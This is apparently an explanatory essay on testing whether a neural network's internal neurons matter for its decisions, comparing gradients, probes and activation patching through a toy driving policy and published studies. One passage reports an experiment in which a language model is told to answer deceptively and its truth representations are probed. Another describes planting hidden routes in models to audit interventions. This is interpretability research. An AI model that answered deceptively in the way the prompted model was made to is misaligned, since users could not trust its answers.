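# The gradient of an action's probability with respect to an internal neuron as a test of whether the neuron matters

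## What the test computes

A neural network that controls an agent turns each observation into an action by passing numbers through many internal units called neurons. Researchers often want to know whether a particular neuron matters for a particular choice. Suppose a neuron in a self-driving car's network becomes active whenever something blocks the road. That neuron may cause the car to brake, or it may just happen to be active at the same time.

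The test measures how fast the probability that the network gives to the chosen action changes when the neuron's value changes by a tiny amount. This rate is the gradient of the action's probability with respect to the neuron. A large gradient suggests that the decision depends on the neuron, and a gradient near zero suggests that it doesn't, but either result can be misleading. A more direct check is to intervene by setting the neuron to a different value, running the rest of the network, and looking at the resulting probability. However, this requires a separate run for each neuron, and a large network has a great many neurons. Computing the gradients for all of them takes only one extra pass, which is the test's main appeal.

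### From an observation to a probability

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and error), defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. The rule takes an observation as input, which may leave out much of the state of the world. Some policies specify a single action, but this section concerns policies that assign a probability to every available action. The agent then samples its action from those probabilities.

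In a modern agent the rule is usually a neural network. The observation goes in as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectifier, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Each later layer does the same with the activations of the layer before it. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations are computed anew for each observation.

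The last layer produces one raw score per action, called the logit. Logits can be any number, so softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If there are two actions, with logits 1.5 and −0.5, the first has probability e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.88. Adding the same amount to both logits wouldn't change this probability, because it depends only on the difference between them. If z is the first logit minus the second, the first action's probability is 1 / (1 + e^−z).

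The arithmetic from here on uses a toy driving policy with two actions, brake and continue. Its one neuron of interest has activation h, which is 1 when an obstacle is plainly ahead and 0 when the road is clear. The logit for braking minus the logit for continuing is z = 4h − 2. With an obstacle ahead, h = 1, so z = 2 and the probability of braking is 0.88.

A language model that writes text is also a policy. Its observation is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and each action appends one token (a word or piece of a word) to the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the number of available actions at 32,000 to 128,000, the size of the vocabulary, and notes that the model needs no separate policy network because its softmax output is already the policy. In *Bottom-up Policy Optimization*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) write out the last step, in which the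 model rescales its final hidden state (the vector of activations at the top of the network) and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token. This gives a logit for each token, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The probability that the next token is "stop" is therefore an action probability in the same sense as the probability of braking.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that an agent can take the most probable token every time instead of sampling. With either method, the choice jumps from one action to another, so it has no useful slope. The test differentiates the action's probability instead because the probability varies smoothly.

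### One backward pass for every neuron

The gradient is the slope of the action's probability as a function of the neuron's activation, h. In the toy policy, raising h from 1 to 1.01 raises the probability of braking from 0.8808 to 0.8849, an increase of 0.0041, or 0.41 per unit of h. As the change in h shrinks, this ratio approaches 0.42, which is the gradient at h = 1. The chain rule gives the same value. The logit difference z rises by 4 for each unit of h, and the probability p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of z, which is 0.105 at p = 0.88. The product of these two rates is 0.42.

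The chain rule multiplies the local slopes from neuron to output, and a computer can apply it to a network of any size. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes an efficient way to do this in two phases. A forward pass runs the network as usual and stores the intermediate values, including each neuron's activation. A backward pass starts at the output, whose slope with respect to itself is 1, and works back toward the input, multiplying by the local slope at each operation. This computes how sensitive the output is to every intermediate value, and the sensitivity to a neuron's activation is that neuron's gradient.

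According to the survey, the backward method computes the whole gradient of a single output in less than six times as many operations as running the function once, and typically two to three times as many, however many variables there are. In the survey's timings on a thermodynamics formula with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as evaluating the formula, compared with about 29 times as long for estimating the gradient by nudging the variables. The gap widens with the number of variables, and a network has far more than 50 neurons. The backward method uses more memory, however, because the forward pass has to store the values that the backward pass will need.

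Most neurons reach the output by more than one path. Balduzzi and Ghifary (2015), in *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies*, call the gradient of the output with respect to a unit that unit's "influence". For networks of rectifiers, they calculate it by multiplying the weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding up the products, leaving out paths that pass through an inactive unit. The gradient therefore includes how later neurons respond to a small change in the unit, but holds fixed all earlier neurons and the others in the same layer.

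### Gradients for inputs, weights and activations

The same backward pass can produce slopes with respect to other things too, and the bare word "gradient" may refer to any of them.

Differentiating with respect to the input gives a saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took an image classifier's score for one class, computed its slope with respect to every pixel, and displayed the sizes of the slopes as an image. The brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. They argued that a network, though far from linear overall, behaves almost like a linear function close to any given image, and that the weights of a linear function show how much each pixel counts. A saliency map for the driving policy would show which part of the camera image braking is sensitive to, but it would not identify any internal unit.

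Training differentiates an output, usually an error or a reward, with respect to the network's weights, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error or raises the reward. Policy gradients, a family of training methods in reinforcement learning, are easy to confuse with the test because of their name, but the term ordinarily refers to the gradient of expected reward with respect to the policy's weights.

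The test holds the network's weights fixed and differentiates the action's probability with respect to a neuron's activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, describe this as applying the method behind saliency maps to internal representations. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) formally extends a measure of an input's influence to neurons, requiring that a neuron which exactly copies an input receive the same influence as that input. Its measure averages the gradient over a distribution of inputs, whereas the basic test uses the gradient in one situation. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) combines the test with the policy gradient, differentiating expected reward with respect to a hidden activation to trace a language model's reasoning to internal components.

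Weight gradients and activation gradients are easy to confuse because they are closely related. Balduzzi and Ghifary show that the gradient with respect to a weight equals the signal coming in along that weight times the influence of the unit it feeds. In the toy policy, the connection from the obstacle neuron has weight 4 and carries the signal h. At h = 1, the gradient with respect to the weight is 1 × 0.105 = 0.105, while the gradient with respect to the activation is 4 × 0.105 = 0.42. When the road is clear, h = 0, and the weight's gradient is exactly zero because the connection carries no signal, but the activation's gradient is again 0.42. A neuron with zero activation can therefore score highly on the test even though training would leave its connection unchanged in that situation.

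### The procedure, and a first discrepancy

Written out in full, the test runs as follows.

1. Fix a situation: one camera image, or one prompt together with the text so far.
2. Choose an action, normally the one that the policy took.
3. Run the network forward and keep the activations.
4. Run a backward pass from that action's probability and read off the gradient with respect to the neuron's activation.
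5. Compare the result with the gradients of other neurons from the same pass, preferably neurons whose activations vary over a similar range.

For the toy policy, the situation is an obstacle ahead and the action is braking. The forward pass gives h = 1 and a probability of 0.88, and the backward pass gives 0.42. A neuron elsewhere in the network that tracks the color of the sky and feeds nothing into z would get 0. The sign carries information too. A positive gradient means that a little more activation makes the action more likely. Had the chosen action been "continue", the obstacle neuron's gradient would have been −0.42, because the two probabilities always add up to one. (Step 4 could also start from a logit, and that choice affects the answer.)

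Intervening on the neuron by setting h to 0, as if the road were clear, lowers the probability of braking from 0.88 to 0.12, a drop of 0.76. The gradient was only 0.42 because it is the slope at the single point h = 1. Extending that slope in a straight line to h = 0 would give a braking probability of 0.46. The real curve is steeper in between, with a slope of 1 at h = 0.5, where the two actions are equally likely. Even in a policy with one neuron and one line of arithmetic, the actual drop is nearly twice the linear estimate.

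### Why finding the information is not enough

Researchers want such a test largely because of the limits of another technique, probing. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether an image contains an obstacle. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) attributes this problem to training the probe separately from the network, so that its accuracy describes the activations without taking the network's output into account. Belinkov cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, making it useless for the network's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the network's representations.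 Barez and colleagues mention that this can happen when a representation retains information from earlier processing that no later step uses.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a network that takes three digits, i, j and k. Its three hidden neurons hold i + j, i + j + k and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is i + j + k and only the second neuron contributes to it. A probe would still recover i + j perfectly from the first neuron and k from the third. The gradients of the output with respect to the three activations are 0, 1 and 0, correctly showing that only the second neuron affects the output.

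*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) observes that many papers use a hidden unit's activation, or its activation times its gradient, as a proxy for the unit's importance. A rectifier's activation is never negative, so on its own it can't show whether the neuron raises or lowers an action's probability, but the sign of the gradient can.

The three-digit network makes the test look more reliable than it is. Every step in that network is linear, so slope and effect agree exactly and a zero gradient means the neuron does nothing. In policies with rectifiers and softmax, neither is guaranteed. Barez and colleagues warn that selecting components by gradient can favor ones with large gradients and no causal importance, and they recommend using attribution methods of this kind for triage and debugging, followed by causal checks.

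## What it means for a neuron to matter for a decision

In the toy driving policy, the gradient of 0.42 and the drop of 0.76 are both correct, but they answer different questions. To say that the obstacle neuron matters for braking can mean any of these:

1. The neuron carries relevant information. Its activation predicts whether there is an obstacle, or whether the car will brake.
2. The output is sensitive to the neuron. A very small change in its activation changes the action probability.
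3. Replacing the neuron's value changes the output. Setting h to some particular other value, such as 0, gives a different probability of braking.
4. Replacing the neuron's value changes the choice. After the replacement, a different action is the most probable one.

All four are true of the obstacle neuron at h = 1, which makes them easy to confuse, but one can be true without the others. Setting h to 0.6 gives z = 0.4 and a braking probability of 0.60. The output has fallen by 0.28, but braking is still the more likely action, and the choice changes only when h drops below 0.5. (If the policy samples its actions, any change in probability also changes how often the car brakes.) A neuron can also carry information without influencing the output at all, as in the three-digit network.

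A probe tests for information and a gradient measures sensitivity. Claims about replacement need an intervention.

### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, borrow a notation from causal inference. They write do(h := h̃) for replacing an activation with a fixed value h̃ and leaving the rest of the computation intact. For an observation x and an action a, the effect of the replacement is

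P(a | x, do(h := h̃)) − P(a | x).

With an obstacle ahead and h̃ = 0, this difference is 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76. A probe instead compares P(a | h) with P(a) to test whether knowing h helps predict the action across recorded situations. It might help only because the sight of an obstacle drives both h and the braking, through separate routes.

Researchers can carry out the intervention they care about in a neural network, which they often can't do in medicine or economics. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes a network as a causal graph that fully accounts for how an input becomes an output. The difficulty is matching the intervention to the claim. When Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

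Researchers often claim that a neuron is necessary or sufficient for a behavior. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) connects each claim to a direction of patching. Noising tests necessity by copying the neuron's activation from a run of the driving policy on a clear road into a run with an obstacle. If the car no longer brakes, the neuron's original value was necessary for braking. Denoising tests sufficiency by copying the obstacle activation into the clear-road run. The toy neuron passes both tests, since noising lowers the probability of braking from 0.88 to 0.12 and denoising raises it from 0.12 to 0.88.

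A neuron can be necessary for a decision without being sufficient, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a policy brakes only if one neuron detects an obstacle and another detects that the obstacle is in the car's lane. Giving either neuron its clear-road value stops the braking, so both are necessary. Giving just one of them its obstacle value on a clear road doesn't cause braking, so neither is sufficient. If the policy instead brakes when either neuron is active, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Noising one neuron at a time then makes both look irrelevant, because the other still triggers braking.

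Mediation is the related question of how much of an obstacle's influence on braking passes through the neuron. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats neurons as intermediate causes of this kind, and calls the influence that passes through one its indirect effect. Write Y(x, h) for the output when the observation is x and the neuron has value h, with a for the obstacle and a′ for the clear road. The two directions of patching then compute

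- noising: Y(a, h(a)) − Y(a, h(a′))
- denoising: Y(a′, h(a)) − Y(a′, h(a′)).

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the noising and denoising effects differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the neuron's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. In the policy that needs both neurons, with Y = 1 for braking and 0 otherwise, noising gives 1 and denoising gives 0, so the interaction is 1. The paper proves that the interaction is zero if everything downstream is linear, and that it can grow with the distance between the two runs.

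The difference can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of language models (components that move information between tokens) by both quantities. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In GPT-2 medium, it was 0.15 on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, where the two prompts used different names. So even after a researcher picks two situations to compare, a component doesn't have a single effect for a gradient to predict.

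### Testing the argument from gradient to relevance

Most steps in the two arguments for the gradient test fail, and small changes to the toy policy are enough to produce counterexamples. The first argument is roughly that if the gradient is large, the output depends on the neuron, so the neuron matters for the decision. The second is that if the gradient is near zero, the neuron doesn't matter.

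If the gradient is nonzero, then by the definition of a derivative, some small change in the neuron's activation alters the action's probability. This is a local result, covering only one situation and tiny changes in the activation. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that averaging gradients over many inputs doesn't remove this limitation, because each gradient in the average is still local.

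A neuron can affect a decision even when its gradient is zero. Suppose a later layer caps the obstacle signal, so that z = 4 × min(h, 1) − 2, and a very close obstacle gives h = 1.5. Small changes in h don't change z, so the gradient is zero. But setting h to 0 lowers the probability of braking from 0.88 to 0.12.

A large gradient doesn't make a neuron decisive either. Suppose we add a neuron k that only varies between 0 and 0.01, with z = 4h + 40k − 2.4. At h = 1 and k = 0.01, z is again 2, and the gradient for k is 4.2, ten times the obstacle neuron's. But k can't change the choice here, because moving it across its whole range lowers the probability of braking only from 0.88 to 0.83. Setting h to 0 lowers that probability to 0.12 or less, depending on k.

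A neuron that determines the decision can also have a small gradient. Suppose the obstacle neuron's signal is rescaled from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of 0 to 100, and its outgoing weight is divided by 100. The policy still behaves identically in every situation, and setting the neuron to 0 has the same effect as before, but the gradient falls from 0.42 to 0.0042.

A nonzero gradient shows that small changes to a neuron affect the action's probability, but in a large language model this is true of almost any neuron upstream of the output. A neuron with many paths to the output has a gradient of exactly zero only if every path is blocked or their contributions happen to cancel. Because a nonzero gradient doesn't distinguish one neuron from another, the researcher needs a threshold or, better, a comparison with other neurons, including some chosen at random.

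| Finding | Conclusion | Does it follow? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe recovers information from the neuron | The policy uses the information | No | An intervention on the neuron |
| The gradient is nonzero | Some small change alters the action probability | Yes, in this situation | Nothing more |
| The gradient is zero | The neuron has no effect | No | Replacing the activation with values from other situations |
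| The gradient is large | The neuron decides the action | No | Checking whether a replacement within its normal range changes the preferred action |
| The gradient is small | The neuron is unimportant | No | The neuron's normal range, then an intervention |
| Noising stops the behavior | The neuron alone would produce it | No | Denoising |
| Denoising restores the behavior | The policy can't do it without the neuron | No | Noising |

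### Probes, gradients and interventions on the same features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared probes with gradients and checked both against interventions. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and looked at whether it answered "True" or "False". A probe on layer 20 could separate true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They broke that layer's activations into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a learned set of 16,384.

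They ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking scored each feature by how closely its direction aligned with the probe's. The gradient ranking scored each feature by the absolute gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False" with respect to the feature's activation, averaged over the dataset. The rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, though this is far more than chance would predict.

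They then ablated sets of 16 features by subtracting their contributions, and measured how often the answer flipped and how much the probe's reading changed.

| Features removed (16 in each set) | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
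| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The model kept answering "True" or "False", so broken output didn't cause the flips. Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does influence behavior. But the features most aligned with it changed the probe's reading much more than the model's answer.

The result is just as much of a problem for gradients, because the top gradient features did several times better than random ones but no better than the top probe features. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that a feature with a steep gradient may push in the wrong direction, or have an activation close to zero in practice. I think the second explanation is more likely, because of how they ranked the features.

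Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, so ablating a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, however steep its gradient. The ranking used the gradient alone and ignored activations. The experiment is therefore evidence against ranking features by gradient alone, but it doesn't show how well gradient times change in activation would do. It also covers only one model, one layer and one kind of question, and a flip rate misses any effect too small to change the answer.

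### Why recorded activations cannot settle the effect

Researchers often look for features by recording activations and outputs over many prompts, then computing correlations, differences between classes or probe weights. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores computed only from these recordings don't, in general, determine the effect of an intervention, or even its sign.

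The proof builds networks that agree on every recorded case and disagree about the intervention. Suppose that the driving policy also has a neuron g for the brake lights of the car ahead, and that g equals h in every recorded drive. Let

z = 4h − 2 + c(g − h).

Since g − h is always zero in the recordings, the recordings and any score computed from them are the same for every value of c. But if h is set to 0 while g stays at 1, the logit difference falls by 4 when c = 0, stays the same when c = 4, and rises by 6 when c = 10. More generally, recorded activations vary only along certain directions, and a term that is constant along those directions can give an edit in any other direction any effect at all. This matters in practice because, in the paper's small groups of prompts, nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the directions that the recordings covered.

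This part of the result does not apply to gradients, because the backward pass uses the network's actual weights. In the example, the gradient of z with respect to h is 4 − c, which distinguishes the three policies. But the gradient is a local slope, so a large edit can have a different effect from the one it predicts.

The same authors tested how much this helps on four language models and eleven tasks by ablating one feature at a time. Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation predicted the correct sign for 91 to 97 percent of the ablations that had any effect, against 17 to 35 percent for a probe. The comparison disadvantages the probe, which read only the final token and was marked wrong whenever it predicted no change. But when they pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the result differed from the gradient estimate by more than half the estimate's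 size in most cases. They also left open whether any feature is necessary or sufficient for the behavior.

### What to put in the neuron's place

These experiments use interventions as the standard for judging gradients, but an intervention requires choosing a value to replace the neuron's own. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the usual replacements: zero, the neuron's average over a dataset, and its value on a different input. The last is called resampling when the other input is chosen at random.

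Zero is the simplest replacement value, and it's natural in the toy policy because h is 0 on a clear road. Suppose instead that the neuron sits at 5 on a clear road and rises to 6 near an obstacle, with z = 4(h − 5) − 2. Replacing 6 with the clear-road value lowers the logit difference by 4. Replacing 6 with zero lowers the logit difference by 24, and most of that drop has nothing to do with obstacles. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average and its deviation on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

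Li and Janson separate two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It can delete information that the network needed, or it can "spoof" the later layers by inserting misleading information. They isolate deletion by searching for the constant that does the least damage on average. Any other replacement that is equally uninformative about the input deletes just as much, so its extra damage must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with the name-completion task. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as resampling. On their account, spoofing caused most of the damage from the standard ablations there.

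A researcher may also want to study the effect of misleading information. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and replaced the output of an early block of neurons with its output on a prompt about the Cologne Carnival. The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions. Over a set of factual prompts, this block ranked first of 24 components by swapping, ninth by zeroing and thirteenth by a gradient-based method. Wrong content disrupted the answer more than missing content did, which suggests that the block passes on something specific about the prompt.

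The choice of replacement value can matter even more when researchers test a circuit, a set of components that they believe accounts for a behavior. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the circuit and replaced everything else. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. Zeros made the circuit look better than it was because they also removed components that had been suppressing the prediction.

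A gradient method's score also depends on the choice of replacement value. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient methods that scored well when tested by swapping in values from another input scored much worse when tested by zero ablation. If the question is whether the car braked because of the obstacle, the relevant replacement is the neuron's value on a matching clear road, which is then also the reference value for any gradient estimate.

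### States that the network never occupies

Even a replacement value taken from a real run can put the network in an unnatural state. With the clear-road value copied in, one neuron's value corresponds to an empty road while the rest of the network's values correspond to an obstacle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is hard to avoid. For example, if the natural pairs of values for two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but copying the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. With enough replacements, some pairs will fall outside any shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes. They also found that three intervention methods commonly used on language models produce unnatural states.

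An unnatural state may open a route to the output that the network never otherwise uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a minimal example with three hidden neurons. The first copies the input x but has an output weight of 0, so the output ignores it. The second is always 0 but has an output weight of 2. The third copies x and has an output weight of 1, so the output is x. Suppose the first two neurons are treated as a single feature, in which both move together, and that feature's value is patched in from another input, x′. The patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of them, and the second neuron's weight of 2 turns the output into x′. The patch therefore succeeds through a feature that has no role in the network's normal operation. The gradient test would also mislead, since the gradients are 0, 2 and 1, and the largest belongs to the second neuron, which is normally always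 0.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Grant and colleagues themselves argue that some divergence is harmless. If a state is unusual only in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, the computation proceeds as it would have without the divergence. If later layers depend only on the sign of a value, an unusual size doesn't matter. Whether divergence is a problem also depends on what the intervention is meant to show. If an intervention makes the car brake by an unnatural route, it still shows that the neuron can control braking, but not that the car normally brakes that way. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) records a similar reply to the three-neuron case, that such effects can still be meaningful.

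In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four language models so that they would know which interventions depended on those routes. The routes were inactive on every test prompt. An intervention's distance from natural activations did not reliably show whether it relied on a planted route. On a task about gendered pronouns, interventions that succeeded through a planted route were often closer to natural states than those that succeeded legitimately. Methods that search for the most effective direction were especially prone to finding the planted routes. On the same task, when the routes drove individual neurons outside their normal ranges, 81 to 100 percent of one such method's successes depended on the routes.

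The results were much better in the unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on later neurons going outside their normal ranges. A check on the planted routes showed that the measure would have caught 80 to 94% of such cases. It caught almost none of the cases in which every neuron stayed within its normal range but the combination was unnatural, so the 0.8% figure doesn't rule those out.

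## Which output to differentiate

A backward pass starts from a single number. In the driving examples so far, that number was the probability of the chosen action, but it could also be the logarithm of that probability, the action's logit, or the difference between two logits. For the same neuron in the same situation, the gradients of these outputs can differ more than a hundredfold and sometimes have opposite signs.

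### The gradient of a softmax probability

Write π_a for the probability of action a and z_a for its logit. The logarithm of a softmax probability is easier to differentiate than the probability itself. With a sum over every action b, it is

log π_a = z_a − log Σ_b e^(z_b).

Now let the neuron's activation h change slightly. The first term changes at the rate ∂z_a/∂h. The second changes at the average of all the logits' rates, weighted by the actions' probabilities. A probability's gradient equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

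∂π_a/∂h = π_a (∂z_a/∂h − Σ_b π_b ∂z_b/∂h).

Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive an equivalent formula for the activation of any hidden unit in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on interpretable classifiers, interprets this to mean that a feature makes a class more probable only if it raises that class's logit faster than the weighted average.

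Suppose the car can also swerve, and the probabilities of braking, swerving and continuing are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A neuron raises their logits at rates of 3, 5 and 0. The average of these rates, weighted by the probabilities, is 3.3, so the gradient of the braking probability is 0.6 × (3 − 3.3) = −0.18. The neuron raises the logit for braking but makes braking less likely, because it raises the logit for swerving more. The gradients for swerving and continuing are 0.51 and −0.33. The three gradients add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to one.

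With only two actions, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference, the same product the chain rule gave for the original driving policy.

### Confident decisions have small gradients

A second driving policy responds more strongly to its obstacle neuron, with z = 10h − 5. When an obstacle is ahead, h = 1, so z = 5 and the probability of braking, p, is 0.993. Because p(1 − p) is only 0.0066, the gradient is 10 × 0.0066 = 0.066, less than a sixth of the original policy's 0.42. Yet setting h to 0 lowers the probability of braking from 0.993 to 0.007, a larger drop than in the original policy, so the gradient gives a lower score to the neuron that has the larger effect.

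More generally, let z = wh − w/2, so that w = 4 gives the original policy and w = 10 the new one. The gradient at h = 1 peaks when w is about 3.1, then falls toward zero as w increases, reaching 0.0009 at w = 20.

The factor p(1 − p) doesn't affect the order of neurons within a single backward pass, because they all share it. It does distort results when a researcher compares situations, averages over them, or applies a fixed threshold. For example, a neuron that changes z at a rate of 1 scores 0.25 when p is 0.5, while one that changes z at a rate of 10 scores only 0.066 when p is about 0.993. An average over many situations therefore mostly reflects those in which the policy was uncertain.

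*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output's probability to estimate the effect of setting the neuron to zero, then combines these scores over a dataset. For the weight-10 neuron, this estimate would be 0.066, while the true effect is 0.987. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) also differentiates the probability of the correct answer, but it averages the gradient over neuron values from zero to the actual activation, so the average includes the steep part of the probability curve.

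Another option is to differentiate an output other than the action's probability. The table compares four outputs for the two driving policies, giving each output's gradient at h = 1 and its actual change when h goes from 1 to 0.

| Output | Gradient, weight 4 | Change, weight 4 | Gradient, weight 10 | Change, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of braking | 0.42 | −0.76 | 0.066 | −0.99 |
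| Log-probability of braking | 0.48 | −2.0 | 0.067 | −5.0 |
| Log-probability of continuing | −3.5 | +2.0 | −9.9 | +5.0 |
| Logit difference | 4 | −4 | 10 | −10 |

The log-probability of the chosen action has almost the same problem as the probability. Its gradient is the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by 1 − p, so it also vanishes as p approaches 1. For the rejected action the factor is −p, which approaches −1, so the gradient stays large when the policy is confident. However, this gradient overstates the effect of a large change. A slope of −9.9 predicts that the log-probability will rise by 9.9 when h goes to 0, which is about twice the actual rise. The gradient of the logit difference predicts the effect exactly for both policies, but only because z is a linear function of h here. In a deep network, the layers between the neuron and the logits can also have slopes near zero,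 and no choice of output fixes that.

*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) argues for log-probability on other grounds. It scores a neuron by how much adding its contribution raises the answer's log-probability, partly because such scores should roughly add up across components, but they don't when the probability is close to 1. If the driving policy starts at z = −5 and two neurons each add 5 to z, the first one counted raises the log-probability of braking by 4.3 and the second by only 0.7. In an example with GPT-2 medium, Heimersheim and Nanda show the log-probability leveling off once the correct answer becomes the top guess, even though the model can still become much more confident.

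### Probability and logit difference in patching experiments

The choice of output also affects the results of interventions, even though they don't depend on a slope. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran the same patching experiments with both measures. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. To look for these heads, Zhang and Nanda ran the model on the sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", and copied in one head's output at a time from a run on the original sentence.

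A harmful head should make "Mary" less likely, but in the altered run "Mary" already had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of about 0.027, and one of the two heads went undetected because its drop was only 0.022. The logit difference detected both. When the researchers swapped all the names for unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. The logit difference still detected both heads, but probability detected neither.

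A probability gradient in the altered run would have the right sign for a harmful head. But at p = 0.03, the factor p(1 − p) is only 0.029, so the gradient would be small for both harmful and helpful heads, even though a helpful head could raise the probability by as much as 0.97.

The choice of output can also change where a computation, such as recalling a fact, seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda patched blocks of neurons in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and compared the effects at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompts by substituting another subject, the last token's total effect was 4.33 times as large measured by probability, but 1.22 times as large measured by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect on probability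 and the middle tokens had the larger effect on logit difference. The experiment provides no independent way to tell which measure was right.

Zhang and Nanda recommend avoiding probability as a measure. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, because each component of a language model adds its output to a running total from which the model computes the logits. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but can't easily do the same to a probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that raising a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

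Counting how often the answer changes loses even more information. In the name-completion experiments of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the average logit difference was about 3.5, which makes the correct name about 33 times as probable as the other. A patch that halved this difference would cut the ratio to about 6 without changing the answer.

### Why a single logit is arbitrary

Differentiating the chosen action's logit also avoids the factor p(1 − p). This choice is common, though sometimes accidental. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), point out that image classifiers in PyTorch usually leave out the final softmax, so methods designed to explain probabilities often end up explaining logits.

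The gradient of a single logit can be misleading because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the neuron. Suppose the weight-10 policy computes a logit of 10h − 5 for braking and 0 for continuing. The gradient of the braking logit is 10. Subtracting 10h from both logits makes the braking logit a constant −5 with a gradient of 0, as if the neuron didn't matter. Subtracting 20h instead makes the gradient −10, as if the neuron made braking less likely. All three versions of the policy give the same probabilities in every situation and have the same logit difference, whose gradient is 10.

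Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made this argument for gradients with respect to a classifier's input. They concluded that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". Yet saliency maps built from single logits often highlight sensible parts of an image. They proposed that this happens because the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. When they trained classifiers to make this implicit model match real images more closely, the gradients became more structured and more explanatory. Training them to make the match worse had the opposite effect. If they are right, a sensible-looking logit gradient may reflect what the network has learned about how objects look, and be little evidence of how it chooses between labels.

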